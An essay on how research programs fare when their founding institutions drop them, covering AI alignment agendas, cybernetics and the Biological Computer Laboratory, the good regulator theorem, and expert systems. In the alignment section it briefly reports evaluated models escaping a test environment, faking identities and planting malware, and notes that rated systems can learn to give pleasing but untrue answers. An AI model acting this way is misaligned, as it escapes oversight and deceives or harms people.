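# What happens to a research program when its founding institution abandons it

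## What does it mean for an institution to abandon a research program?

A research program is a line of work whose participants share core assumptions, problems and methods. Most programs have a founding institution, the laboratory, company, nonprofit or funder that supplied the first money and staff, and usually the name. The institution abandons the program when it withdraws money, staff or endorsement. The program is then orphaned, and other people may or may not carry it on. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things, was orphaned in this way, as were expert systems, the rule-based software that companies bought in the 1980s. More recently, the same has happened to several lines of work in AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

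An institution has a payroll and can close on a given date, but whether its research program has ended is a judgment about what researchers are doing. People easily mistake the end of the institution for the end of the program, since the two often share a name and a website.

### What holds a program together

The best-known account of research programs comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that great scientific achievements are typically programs rather than isolated hypotheses. A program has a hard core of a few claims that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when observations conflict with predictions. The hard core alone often predicts nothing. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that Newton's laws of motion and gravitation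 do not predict what will appear in the night sky until astronomers add the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. A failed prediction therefore shows only that something in the core or the auxiliary assumptions is wrong, and researchers have to choose what to change.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same choice twice, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, he kept Newton's law, added an unseen planet to the belt of assumptions around it, and in 1846 found Neptune by calculation, as Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* recounts. In the 1850s he found a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit and eventually proposed another new planet, Vulcan, which astronomers never found. According to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy*, they needed Einstein's general relativity to compute Mercury's orbit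 accurately.

Lakatos called a program progressive when changes to the belt yield new predictions and some of them come true, as with Neptune. A program is degenerating when the changes only accommodate known facts, or when its new predictions keep failing. One failed prediction, such as Vulcan, does not make a program degenerate, though a long run of them would, and Lakatos thought astronomers were right to stay with Newton through decades of trouble explaining Mercury's orbit. He offered no rule for when to quit. He held that members of a degenerating program can honestly stay and try to turn it around, so long as they keep its record public, and that a young program may need decades to become progressive.

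Lakatos's account doesn't mention employers, so a program can change hands completely and still be the same program, provided somebody accepts the core and keeps working on the belt. The account fits some fields better than others. Lakatos's favorite cases came from physics, and a program in engineering or mathematics may never predict anything comparable to the existence of a planet. For those fields it is more natural to ask whether researchers are solving new problems, the measure that the philosopher Larry Laudan preferred.

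### Believing a theory and working on it

In 1977 Laudan separated two decisions that people often confuse: accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) illustrates the difference with John Dalton's atomic theory, which chemists had good reason to pursue but weak grounds for accepting. They already had a theory of "elective affinities", on which elements combine more readily with some partners than with others. That theory had a century of support and explained many reactions. Atomism had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists a great deal of work to do in determining relative atomic weights.

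Pursuit in this sense covers stating an idea precisely, applying it to new areas, and working out its consequences and testing them. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, stress that none of this requires thinking the idea true, or even the best explanation available. Work on a program can also stop without anyone rejecting its ideas, because the program succeeded. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, ended a research program by solving a long-standing problem.

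An institution that stops funding a program has decided not to pursue it, but often has not decided whether others should. Fischer distinguishes what is worth pursuing for a whole research community from what is worth pursuing for one person with particular training and equipment, and the same distinction applies to organizations. The institution is usually also comparing the program with other projects. Duerr and Fischer defend an economic view on which one project deserves preference over another if its expected gain in knowledge is greater relative to its cost. A laboratory can therefore drop a program that everyone there still thinks is sound.

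Laudan advised pursuing whichever program has the highest rate of progress, meaning the number of new problems solved per unit of time. One problem is that the rate depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks weak since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 but superb over the past century. Fischer notes in a footnote that the rate also depends on how many people are working, which is a worse problem for orphaned programs. A line of research may stand still only because everyone is busy elsewhere. When an institution reassigns its staff, the program's rate of progress drops, and the drop then appears to justify the reassignment.

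### AI alignment and its agendas

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. The measure is only a stand-in for what they want, so a system whose answers are rated by people may learn to give pleasing answers, true or not. Systems that act on their own can go wrong more dramatically. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), models that the AI company OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment, faked identities and planted malware on Hugging Face, a site on which much open-source AI depends. Alignment researchers look for ways to train, check or design systems to prevent such failures.

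AI safety researchers usually call their research programs agendas. *Methodology*, the notes to a yearly review of these agendas, loosely defines an agenda by similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas range from the tightly organized "Circuits" work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, to "iterative alignment", roughly the practice of correcting models' faults as they appear, which is enormous and has no leader.

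Agendas toward the first extreme often belong to one organization because experiments on the most capable models need access from the companies that build them, and funding tends to come in large amounts from a few sources. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, which grew out of a vision that one man, David Dalrymple, had spent five years forming. The subject is also young. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that helped to start it, recalls topics that once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department". An agenda may depend on one leader and one budget, and when it loses either, outsiders tend to assume that it has ended.

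### How institutions let go

A funder can leave, a host can close a unit, leaders can change strategy, a founder can depart, or a larger team can absorb a smaller one. Often several of these happen together.

An institution can abandon a research program without having reviewed the research and found it poor. In 2024 the foundation Good Ventures, the main source of money behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stopped funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It apologized to the grantees and wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that another funder had committed to supporting the insect welfare work of one grantee, the research group Rethink Priorities, through 2026, but that the group's other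 projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure money. Other funders are forced to stop. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the team at its charitable Future Fund resigned. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quoted their regret over "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

The Future of Humanity Institute says its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 and blames "administrative headwinds". According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the institute conceded in its final report that staying open might have required more effort on university politics.

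Within about half a year, the Safeguarded AI program changed strategy and a founder, Dalrymple, stepped down as director. The program aims to prove mathematically that AI-written software and control systems behave safely. Part of the plan was to pay a team to develop specialized AI that could use the program's proof tools. By late 2025 Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the needed abilities anyway, and he told colleagues that he would probably not select a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls the agency's chief technology officer replying, "What if we just stop it right now?", which they did. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had in effect been running the program alongside him, took over as director.

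In Lakatos's terms, this looks like an adjustment to the protective belt. ARIA said its conviction in the vision was "unchanged", but it gave up assumptions about the pace of AI progress and about whether dangerous models would become openly available. Whether the adjustment was progressive depends on what the tools eventually deliver.

Absorption is the hardest form to judge from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive as its head of safety systems left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second such arrangement in under two years. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, but neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for biological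 and cyber risks. The Next Web presents both a case against the change, that no single team sees the whole picture any more, and a case for it, that the analysts now sit beside the engineers. An organization chart doesn't show whether the staff still have the time and authority to ask the old questions. If they do, the program has only moved, but if product deadlines crowd those questions out, it has ended without an announcement.

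### What can survive, and how to tell

A research program's people, problems, results, tools, institutions and name can each continue or end independently of the others. Establishing what happened to each requires different evidence.

| Part | Good evidence that it is alive | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Former members spend working time on the same questions and train newcomers | Former members have research jobs somewhere |
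| Problems | People who never worked at the founding institution choose to work on them | The problems appear on lists of open questions |
| Results | New work relies on them and would fail without them | New papers cite them as history |
| Tools | Someone maintains them and outsiders use them | The code is still online |
| Institutions, such as journals and societies | The journal or society still brings out new work on the program's problems | The journal still appears, on other subjects |
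| Name | Researchers choose it for new work | An old organization keeps it |

A program's people matter for more than their number because they carry tacit knowledge, which colleagues learn by working together and never fully write down. A successor is a person, group or field that takes up part of an orphaned program. A program may have several successors that hardly know of one another.

The fate of a research program's name or organization doesn't reliably show what happened to its work. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ended, but its problems moved elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI had become independent, and according to the Future of Humanity Institute, AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centers now pursue its topics. The institute is judging its own legacy, so this claim calls for some caution. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers,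 calls the oral history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* an "epitaph" and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. At ARIA, Safeguarded AI keeps its name and tools under a new director, but ARIA has turned the applications toward cybersecurity and dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids.

Counting publications under the old name can lead to the same mistake. The count is too low when successors relabel the ideas or work without publishing, and too high when the name has other uses. The yearly alignment review ran into all of these problems. *Methodology* notes that the review's search for "alignment" also caught papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated subject, that some academics prefer the rival term "steerability", and that several active organizations had no public output that year. Even a rising count can be hard to interpret. The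 review had about 800 links in 2025, up from about 300 in 2024, but its compilers estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year. That growth would have brought the total to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search.

Timing also distorts the picture, since papers that researchers began before a closure can keep appearing for years after it. A sounder method is to start from the program's core assumptions and look for recent work that depends on them, whatever that work is called. This is slow and requires someone who knows the ideas well enough to recognize them without the name.

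## What became of cybernetics after its sponsors withdrew?

Cybernetics lost its funders and its leading American laboratory, and its name largely fell out of use. Tracing it therefore means looking for its core assumption, that machines, animals and societies all steer themselves by feedback and that one theory could cover them all. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for "steersman".

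A household thermostat shows how feedback works. Suppose it is set to 20°C and turns the furnace on when the room cools to 19.5°C and off when the room reaches 20.5°C. If someone opens a window, the room loses heat faster and the furnace runs for more of each hour. The thermostat keeps the room near 20°C without any information about the window or the weather, because it uses only the difference between the temperature it measures and the one its owner chose.

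The temperature determines whether the furnace runs, and the furnace changes the temperature. Because of this circular causation, the thermostat behaves as if it were aiming at 20°C, though every step is ordinary physics. This gave cyberneticians a way to explain purpose in physical terms. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed an explanation of this kind for purposeful behavior in general.

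### The Macy conferences

The field took shape at ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored in New York between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson took part. The participants agreed on little. When the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented his work on how a system regains its balance after a disturbance, Bigelow replied that it "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". Mead said in 1968 that they had hoped for a common language across the disciplines, but "the whole thing fragmented". In *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Umpleby (2008) suggests that the movement may never have come together, because people stayed in their home disciplines.

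In the early 1950s Wiener also broke with McCulloch. Umpleby cites a 2005 Wiener biography by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who trace the break to a family quarrel rather than a scientific one. In 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, the engineers who wanted to build intelligent machines set up artificial intelligence as a separate field. The biologists, psychologists and philosophers who wanted to understand the brain stayed with cybernetics, and the two groups had little to do with each other afterward. So cybernetics lost its first sponsor, the friendship of its two best-known founders and many of its engineers before its main American laboratory opened.

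### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist who had edited the Macy proceedings, wanted to continue the work of the conferences. On 1 January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. The historian Albert Müller writes in *A Brief History of the BCL* that the university let him run it more or less as he liked. He had this freedom because almost all of the money came from outside the university. Even the secretary's salary came out of research grants.

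Müller reprints a list of all 25 grants. Seventeen came from the armed forces, including eleven from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Other funders included the Public Health Service, the National Science Foundation and NASA. At the time the military had enormous budgets for research with no military purpose, and the laboratory never supplied a product that the military used.

Early on, Paul Weston, a graduate student, built the numa-rete, a panel of photocells that counted the objects placed on it, whatever their shapes. Its cells worked simultaneously, and its circuits followed McCulloch's idealized neurons, an ancestor of today's neural networks. Murray Babcock built an "artificial ear", which analyzed the frequencies in a sound with banks of filters working in parallel. Hutchinson, in *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, counts these devices among the earliest parallel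 computers. Ashby joined in 1961, and later the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana came to work on the biology of cognition.

By the late 1960s the laboratory had moved toward language, philosophy and experimental teaching. Students in a 1968–69 course on problem solving produced *The Whole University Catalog*, an unauthorized guide to the university that sold for a dollar, and von Foerster had to answer for its contents at a hearing. The laboratory's work ranged widely, but few people there could follow all of it. Maturana recalled no general meetings. Von Foerster talked to every group and understood them all, but the groups did not necessarily understand one another. The laboratory depended so heavily on him and on one Air Force office that losing either would put it in trouble.

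### How the money ran out

At the height of the protests against the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research money to projects with a direct military application. Its supporters wanted to reduce the Pentagon's presence on campuses, but the projects that lost funding were the ones with the least to do with war. Umpleby recalls in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* that von Foerster told the Pentagon that research on cognition had no application to a military mission, and the laboratory was no longer eligible.

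At about the same time, the Air Force office dissolved its information sciences directorate and pushed out the two officials who had backed this kind of work, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson. They had just told another of their grantees, Ernst von Glasersfeld at the University of Georgia, that his contract would continue with more money and another post. On 6 January 1970 von Glasersfeld, who had three other people on the payroll, came back from vacation and learned from a telegram that there had been no money since December.

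The letters in Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* describe how the Illinois laboratory lost its funding and staff. In July 1970 von Foerster was in Washington nearly every second week, looking for someone to take over the projects, and described the place as a "madhouse full of paranoiacs (with justification)". In August the philosopher Gotthard Günther, one of the laboratory's two permanent professors, learned that the Air Force would not renew his grant. Two years later the laboratory had one assistant left, whom von Foerster was paying with his own money.

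His most ambitious rescue attempt was a proposal for $917,841 over four years, submitted in February 1972 to the National Science Foundation, which had a new program for research on national needs. Von Foerster and Weston envisioned a system in which people would use terminals in their everyday surroundings to ask questions in ordinary language, and each question would become part of the database. Müller compares these plans with non-commercial ideas of what became the Internet. Reviewers at the time were less impressed, and one, apparently familiar with work at MIT, called the project "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The foundation rejected the proposal. The laboratory's last grant came from POINT, a small San Francisco foundation, which it had asked for $16,000. The grant paid for *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, an anthology that students compiled and teachers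 elsewhere later reprinted.

Histories date the end of the laboratory anywhere from 1974 to 1976 because it closed in stages. In June 1974 von Foerster applied to retire, and by his account the head of his department sighed audibly with relief at the news. The POINT grant ended that August, and he left his post in the autumn with twelve graduate students still to look after. The university's own articles use 1975, the year he went to California. In July of that year, his wife Mai was still urging him there to tell correspondents that "BCL is closed, finis". The laboratory finished winding down, including for the remaining doctoral students, in 1976, when Kenneth Wilson, a former student, issued its collected publications on microfiche. Umpleby also dates von Foerster's retirement to 1976, but the letters contradict this.

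### Who or what was to blame?

Von Foerster regarded the closure as his personal failure to raise money, and his memories of it were vague. Umpleby, a former student at the laboratory, blamed politics, above all the Mansfield Amendment. Müller thinks neither account is wrong but both leave out the Air Force office. In his view, the crisis followed directly from the removal of Wooster and Swanson, and the decline, which he dates from 1970, was "due to a lack of funding only".

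The list of grants supports part of this. In October 1970, after Congress had acted, the Air Force office gave the laboratory a new grant that ran until September 1972. The amendment therefore did not end the funding immediately, and who remained in the office to interpret it plausibly mattered a good deal. The letters also suggest that von Foerster blamed himself unfairly, since he was writing proposals past midnight and through the weekends.

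But "lack of funding only" is an overstatement. The amendment applied to every laboratory with military money, and Hutchinson notes that research funds, "military and otherwise", were by then going to artificial intelligence, robotics, computer science and cognitive science, where cybernetic ideas had more immediate uses. Von Foerster had found it hard to keep his Pentagon sponsors interested in Weston's language project. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, also refused him. Umpleby says this was because the officials running its new program did not know the history of cybernetics, but they may have known enough and preferred other work. The university, which had never paid for much of the laboratory, had no successor ready and showed little wish to find one. The law and the upheaval at the Air Force explain why the crisis came around 1970, but not why nobody else stepped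 in.

### The successors

Umpleby sorts the descendants of the Macy group into roughly four traditions. The tradition of Alan Turing and von Neumann became computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics. Wiener's became part of electrical engineering, McCulloch's became what von Foerster called second-order cybernetics, and Bateson and Mead's went into the social sciences. The scheme is useful, but it treats very different kinds of descent alike.

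Control engineering has the strongest claim to the feedback loop. The field covers everything from thermostats to automated assembly lines, and it did not depend on the survival of cybernetics, because engineers were already designing automatic control systems during the Second World War, before Wiener's book. When cybernetics ended, they mostly just lost a label. Technology and Society, reviewing a history of the field, notes that engineers applied increasingly sophisticated feedback theory to complex systems but largely avoided the word "cybernetics" after the 1950s.

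Cognitive science and artificial intelligence, which had earlier competed with cybernetics, took over many of its questions about perception, memory and language, along with the money for studying them. Cybernetics had asked how brains and machines could organize themselves, whereas most early work in artificial intelligence consisted of programming computers to follow steps that a person had written.

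Complex systems research is the hardest case to judge. It studies how order arises from many interacting parts, the subject of the laboratory's 1961 conference on self-organization. James Crutchfield of the Santa Fe Institute, a center of the field, writes in *Requisite Complexity* that today's work "can be appreciated as a revival and extension" of Wiener's cybernetics. Umpleby complains that the Santa Fe writers rarely refer to cybernetics and have reinvented its key ideas. If so, the problems survived, but some of the earlier work was not passed on and researchers had to redo it. *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory* (Maiellaro, 2008) reports that in 2008 the American Society for Cybernetics and an annual complex systems symposium held their conferences together at Illinois for the first time.

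**Autopoiesis** came directly out of the laboratory's circle. Maturana and his student Francisco Varela used the word for the way a living thing continually produces its own components and so maintains itself as a unit. With Ricardo Uribe, they modeled this on one of the university's computers, in a simulation where links kept decaying and being replaced while the whole held together. The earliest versions of the theory appeared as reports of the laboratory. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later brought it into his theory of social systems, along with several of von Foerster's ideas, and this gave those ideas a large readership in Germany. Opinions of the theory's worth differ sharply, and *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dismisses it as "flaky metaphysics". It is easier to show that this successor stayed active than that it made progress.

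Von Foerster took **second-order cybernetics** with him when he retired to California. He had introduced the term in 1974, while the laboratory was closing, for the study of "observing systems" as opposed to observed ones. Someone studying a thermostat in the ordinary way asks how it holds the room at 20°C. A second-order cybernetician also asks who is describing it, and why that person counted the furnace as part of the system but not the owner who chose the temperature. In California, von Foerster began to lecture at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, and ideas that his Illinois colleagues had not accepted reached a wider audience than they had at the laboratory, spreading among family therapists and later among management consultants.

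The American Society for Cybernetics also carried on this work, although it had started for different reasons. A Washington lunch club whose members included people from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM founded it in 1964, when some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the society lost a dispute with the publisher of its *Journal of Cybernetics*. The journal continued without the society and published mainly engineering, while the society's members were moving toward biology and the social sciences. By the late 1970s the society had stopped meeting and had a rival in Philadelphia. It recovered, usually with fewer than 400 members, but its membership fell to about 100 after it decided in 1987 to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics, a more philosophical branch of the field.

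Some parts of cybernetics had no sizable successor. According to History of Anthropology Review, it had "fizzled out" of anthropology by the 1970s, despite the hopes of Mead and Bateson. The few American university programs in the subject usually closed when their founders retired or died. None of the fields that took up the rest of cybernetics fully inherited its founders' main ambition, a shared language in which an engineer, a physiologist and an anthropologist could work on the same problem.

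### Why the name faded

The standard history is Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), which traces the decline of the word "cybernetics" alongside the rise of "information". On Kline's account, cybernetics was too many things: a field of study, a worldview, a theory of automation, a buzzword and a fad. Popularity diluted the word's meaning. Wiener died in 1964 and McCulloch in 1969, and a less sympathetic younger generation took over. By the 1980s, according to the British Society for Literature and Science's review of the book, "information" was the keyword of the age, and only the prefix "cyber" remained of cybernetics in everyday speech.

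Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory in 1948, the same year as Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but information theory lasted longer. Shannon left aside what messages mean and asked only how much uncertainty they remove. The outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever anyone has bet on it. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* attributes the longer life of information theory chiefly to this narrowness. Students could learn and use Shannon's equations without joining a movement, but cybernetics had no particular set of equations that could continue to carry its name.

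Kline holds that cybernetics in the United States ended in 1975. Cyberneticians objected, and in 2016 the journal *Constructivist Foundations* published a special issue on second-order cybernetics in reply. By then work in the field had shifted largely to Europe, where societies, conferences and journals had been growing slowly since the 1950s. Umpleby accepts that the American branch has neither university programs nor government research money. The disagreement is partly about what counts as cybernetics. Kline is right that it ended as a science recognized by American funders and universities, though people went on doing it, as his critics say.

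### The good regulator theorem

In June 1970, while von Foerster was commuting to Washington, a journal received a short paper from Ashby and Roger Conant, a graduate of the laboratory. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Engineers had regarded modeling as optional. The paper's title is much better known than its proof, and the paper has more than 1,700 citations.

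The theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, *S*, a regulator that takes an action, *R*, and an outcome, *Z*, that depends on both. A good regulator in the paper's sense makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured unpredictability with Shannon's entropy,

*H(Z)* = −Σ *p(z)* log₂ *p(z)*,

where *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*. A room that is equally likely to end up at 18°C or 20°C has an entropy of one bit, and a room that always ends up at 20°C has an entropy of zero.

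Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and a controller can heat the room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats in the cold, cools in the heat and otherwise does nothing, the room is always at 20°C. If running a fan on mild days also leaves the room at 20°C, a controller that tosses a coin between the fan and doing nothing performs just as well, but is needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby showed that a best regulator can choose randomly only between actions that lead to the same outcome. If its random choices in some state led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of those was already more common overall. Without the needless coin tosses, the regulator takes one definite action in each state of the system, so its action is a function of that state.

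In the theorem, "model" means only that function. A card listing three kinds of weather with a setting beside each would qualify, as would a device that always did the same thing, if that one action suited every state. The proof doesn't require the regulator to store or reconstruct anything about the system. Low entropy is also a strange definition of success, since a controller that reliably keeps the house at 5°C does as well as one that keeps it at 20°C. The ordinary thermostat, the field's favorite example, doesn't fit the setup, because it reacts to the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and has no access to the weather. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

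For decades people cited the title anyway. Mathematically minded readers who went back to the proof found it hard to follow. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the notation and in 2016 worked out his own guess at the intended theorem. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, an online commentary, judges the main result "correct but trivial". *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticizes the nonstandard symbols and cybernetics jargon. Some of the difficulty is probably just bad writing, but some may come from lost tacit knowledge, since people at the laboratory could have asked Ashby what he meant.

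John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* in 2021. He wrote that the original paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper", and then looked for conditions under which the title would be true.

His first change was to let the regulator see only some data, *X*, that bear on the system's state, *S*. The simplest optimal regulator then acts on *P(S|X)*, the probabilities of the possible states given the data, and treats two sets of data alike if they give the same probabilities. This is more realistic, but it has the old flaw because a long enough list pairing data with actions would still work.

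The important change is an information bottleneck. The regulator receives the data and must compress them into a limited memory, *M*, before it is given one of many possible goals. Imagine a household computer that reads a month of sensor records, keeps a short summary and deletes the rest. The next day its owner may ask for a warm bedroom, a low bill or a dry cellar. The computer can't have stored the right answer in advance, because the goal had not been set. If the possible goals are varied enough that every difference in the probabilities matters to at least one of them, then a memory that allows the best action and wastes no space must contain exactly *P(S|X)*. This is a model in the usual sense, a record of the system's probable state that serves many purposes.

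Wentworth and his readers work on or near agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and when people can trust them. They want to know whether a system that performs well across many tasks must contain a model of the world, which researchers might then look for inside it. The repaired theorem shows that it must in an idealized case, where the regulator is perfectly successful and stores nothing superfluous. No trained system meets either condition. Others have kept working on the theorem, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect both the outcome and what the regulator observes.

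Nobody planned for the paper to be passed on. It had appeared in an ordinary journal with a memorable claim in its title, and some fifty years later it reached people who had a use for it. Most of them had no other connection with cybernetics. They took up one question from it and had to supply most of the answer themselves.

### The papers

Historians have fared better than the theorem's readers because some of the laboratory's records survive. Before the laboratory closed, von Foerster sorted hundreds of files and thousands of reprints and letters, and the university archives took some of them. Wilson's microfiche preserved the work of just over a hundred authors. These records mattered because, as one interviewer found, nobody at the university remembered the laboratory within ten years of its closure. Its building was demolished in the early 1990s.

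In 2017 the National Endowment for the Humanities agreed to fund a year-long project to begin digitizing the papers of von Foerster, Ashby, Wiener and McCulloch. Hutchinson (2017) explains in *ECE ILLINOIS and Illinois Archives to open window on cybernetic past* that the papers were spread over four institutions in two countries, and that the archivists also planned a prototype website to link them. The laboratory's own proposals, reports and publications are now online in the University of Illinois Library's *Biological Computer Laboratory Publications (Digital Surrogates)*. The library does not describe each item precisely, so readers must browse the folders or write to an archivist, which is easier for those who already know what to look for.

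Material that enthusiasts maintained on their own has been more fragile. The American Society for Cybernetics' *ASC Working Group WG Archives* recommends one member's website as a "treasure trove" on autopoiesis and Maturana, but notes that his hosting plan has expired. The link leads to a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

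## What became of expert systems after the 1980s boom?

Cybernetics had depended on a few patrons and one laboratory, but by the mid-1980s expert systems had the backing of governments, large corporations and many new software companies. Most of these backers lost interest within about five years. The researchers' core assumption was that people are good at their jobs mainly because of what they know. If so, programmers could interview an expert, write the knowledge down as rules, and have a fairly simple program apply them.

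### Three rules run by hand

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that applies them, the inference engine. Each rule has an if-part, which describes a situation, and a then-part, which gives an action. Suppose a computer manufacturer checks its orders with three rules:

- **Controller rule:** if the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- **Slot rule:** if a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
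- **Cabinet rule:** if a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and a processor that fills the only cabinet. The engine compares these facts with the if-part of every rule. Only the controller rule matches, so the engine adds a controller and compares again. The controller needs a slot and none is free, so the cabinet rule matches and the engine adds a cabinet. The slot rule then matches, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. No more rules match, so the engine stops.

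The programmer never specified that sequence. If the first cabinet had had room, the engine would have skipped the cabinet rule. The history on the website of CLIPS, a rule language that NASA built, describes the same cycle of matching, choosing and acting. In practice, rules interfere with one another, even though in principle anyone can improve such a system by adding a rule and leaving the others alone. Suppose a new rule removes the latest item whenever an order goes over budget. If the controller puts the order over budget, the budget rule removes it, the controller rule adds it back, and the engine never stops.

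These rules don't explain why a disk drive needs a controller. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called systems of this general kind "middle-road" because they relied on experts' knowledge and ready-made tactics instead of first principles. Systems that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems.

### Where the program began and who paid

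The historian Thomas Haigh recounts the boom in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). In the late 1960s Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, launched the Heuristic Programming Project. Its first system, DENDRAL, proposed structures for chemical compounds from their formulas and mass spectrometer readings. Another, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. Feigenbaum's group then removed MYCIN's medical rules and called the remaining reasoning program EMYCIN, a "shell" that others could fill with rules about different subjects.

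"Knowledge engineers" filled a shell by interviewing experts, running draft rules on test cases, and going back to the expert about each mistake. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for a system to match a highly competent professional.

Shells made expert systems look like a product, and investors put money into startups that sold them. Governments followed, largely out of fear of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could communicate with in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present the project as a threat to American industry. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and Europe started programs of their own.

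Expert systems were publicized far more than they were used day to day. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described the Hubble system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Almost every textbook cited XCON, originally called R1, which did on a large scale what the three rules above do. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose among hundreds of components for its VAX computers. Most orders were one of a kind, and DEC had failed several times to automate checking them with ordinary programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype in about three months, and DEC's staff saw it in April 1979. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that he guessed the prototype contained half the knowledge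 it needed. It contained about a third, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

In a trial on 50 orders, XCON made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began using it in January 1980. The table's figures up to 1980 come from McDermott. The later figures come from *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, who worked at DEC, and from Wright (1993), who reports the highest count as an estimate.

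| Date | Rules in XCON | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Experts had corrected its mistakes |
| June 1980 | about 500 | McDermott's team had rewritten it in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and more corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | It covered all VAX-11 models and some other machines |
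| Later in the 1980s | up to 6,000 | Further additions |

Carnegie Mellon did nearly all of the development for two years, and DEC took over in January 1981. The handover worked, but most of the engineers in DEC's new group had no experience of AI, and Polit writes that they needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain the system. DEC later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, which suggests that much of the skill was tacit.

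The maintainers never caught up, because DEC kept changing its products. Wright cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. McDermott had found rules easy to add, though he conceded that adding them piecemeal made the system as a whole convoluted. An engineer who helped bring XCON into DEC was more critical in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*. He remembered that each batch of new rules sent the program into endless loops, which took hours to trace. The programmers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the purpose of using rules.

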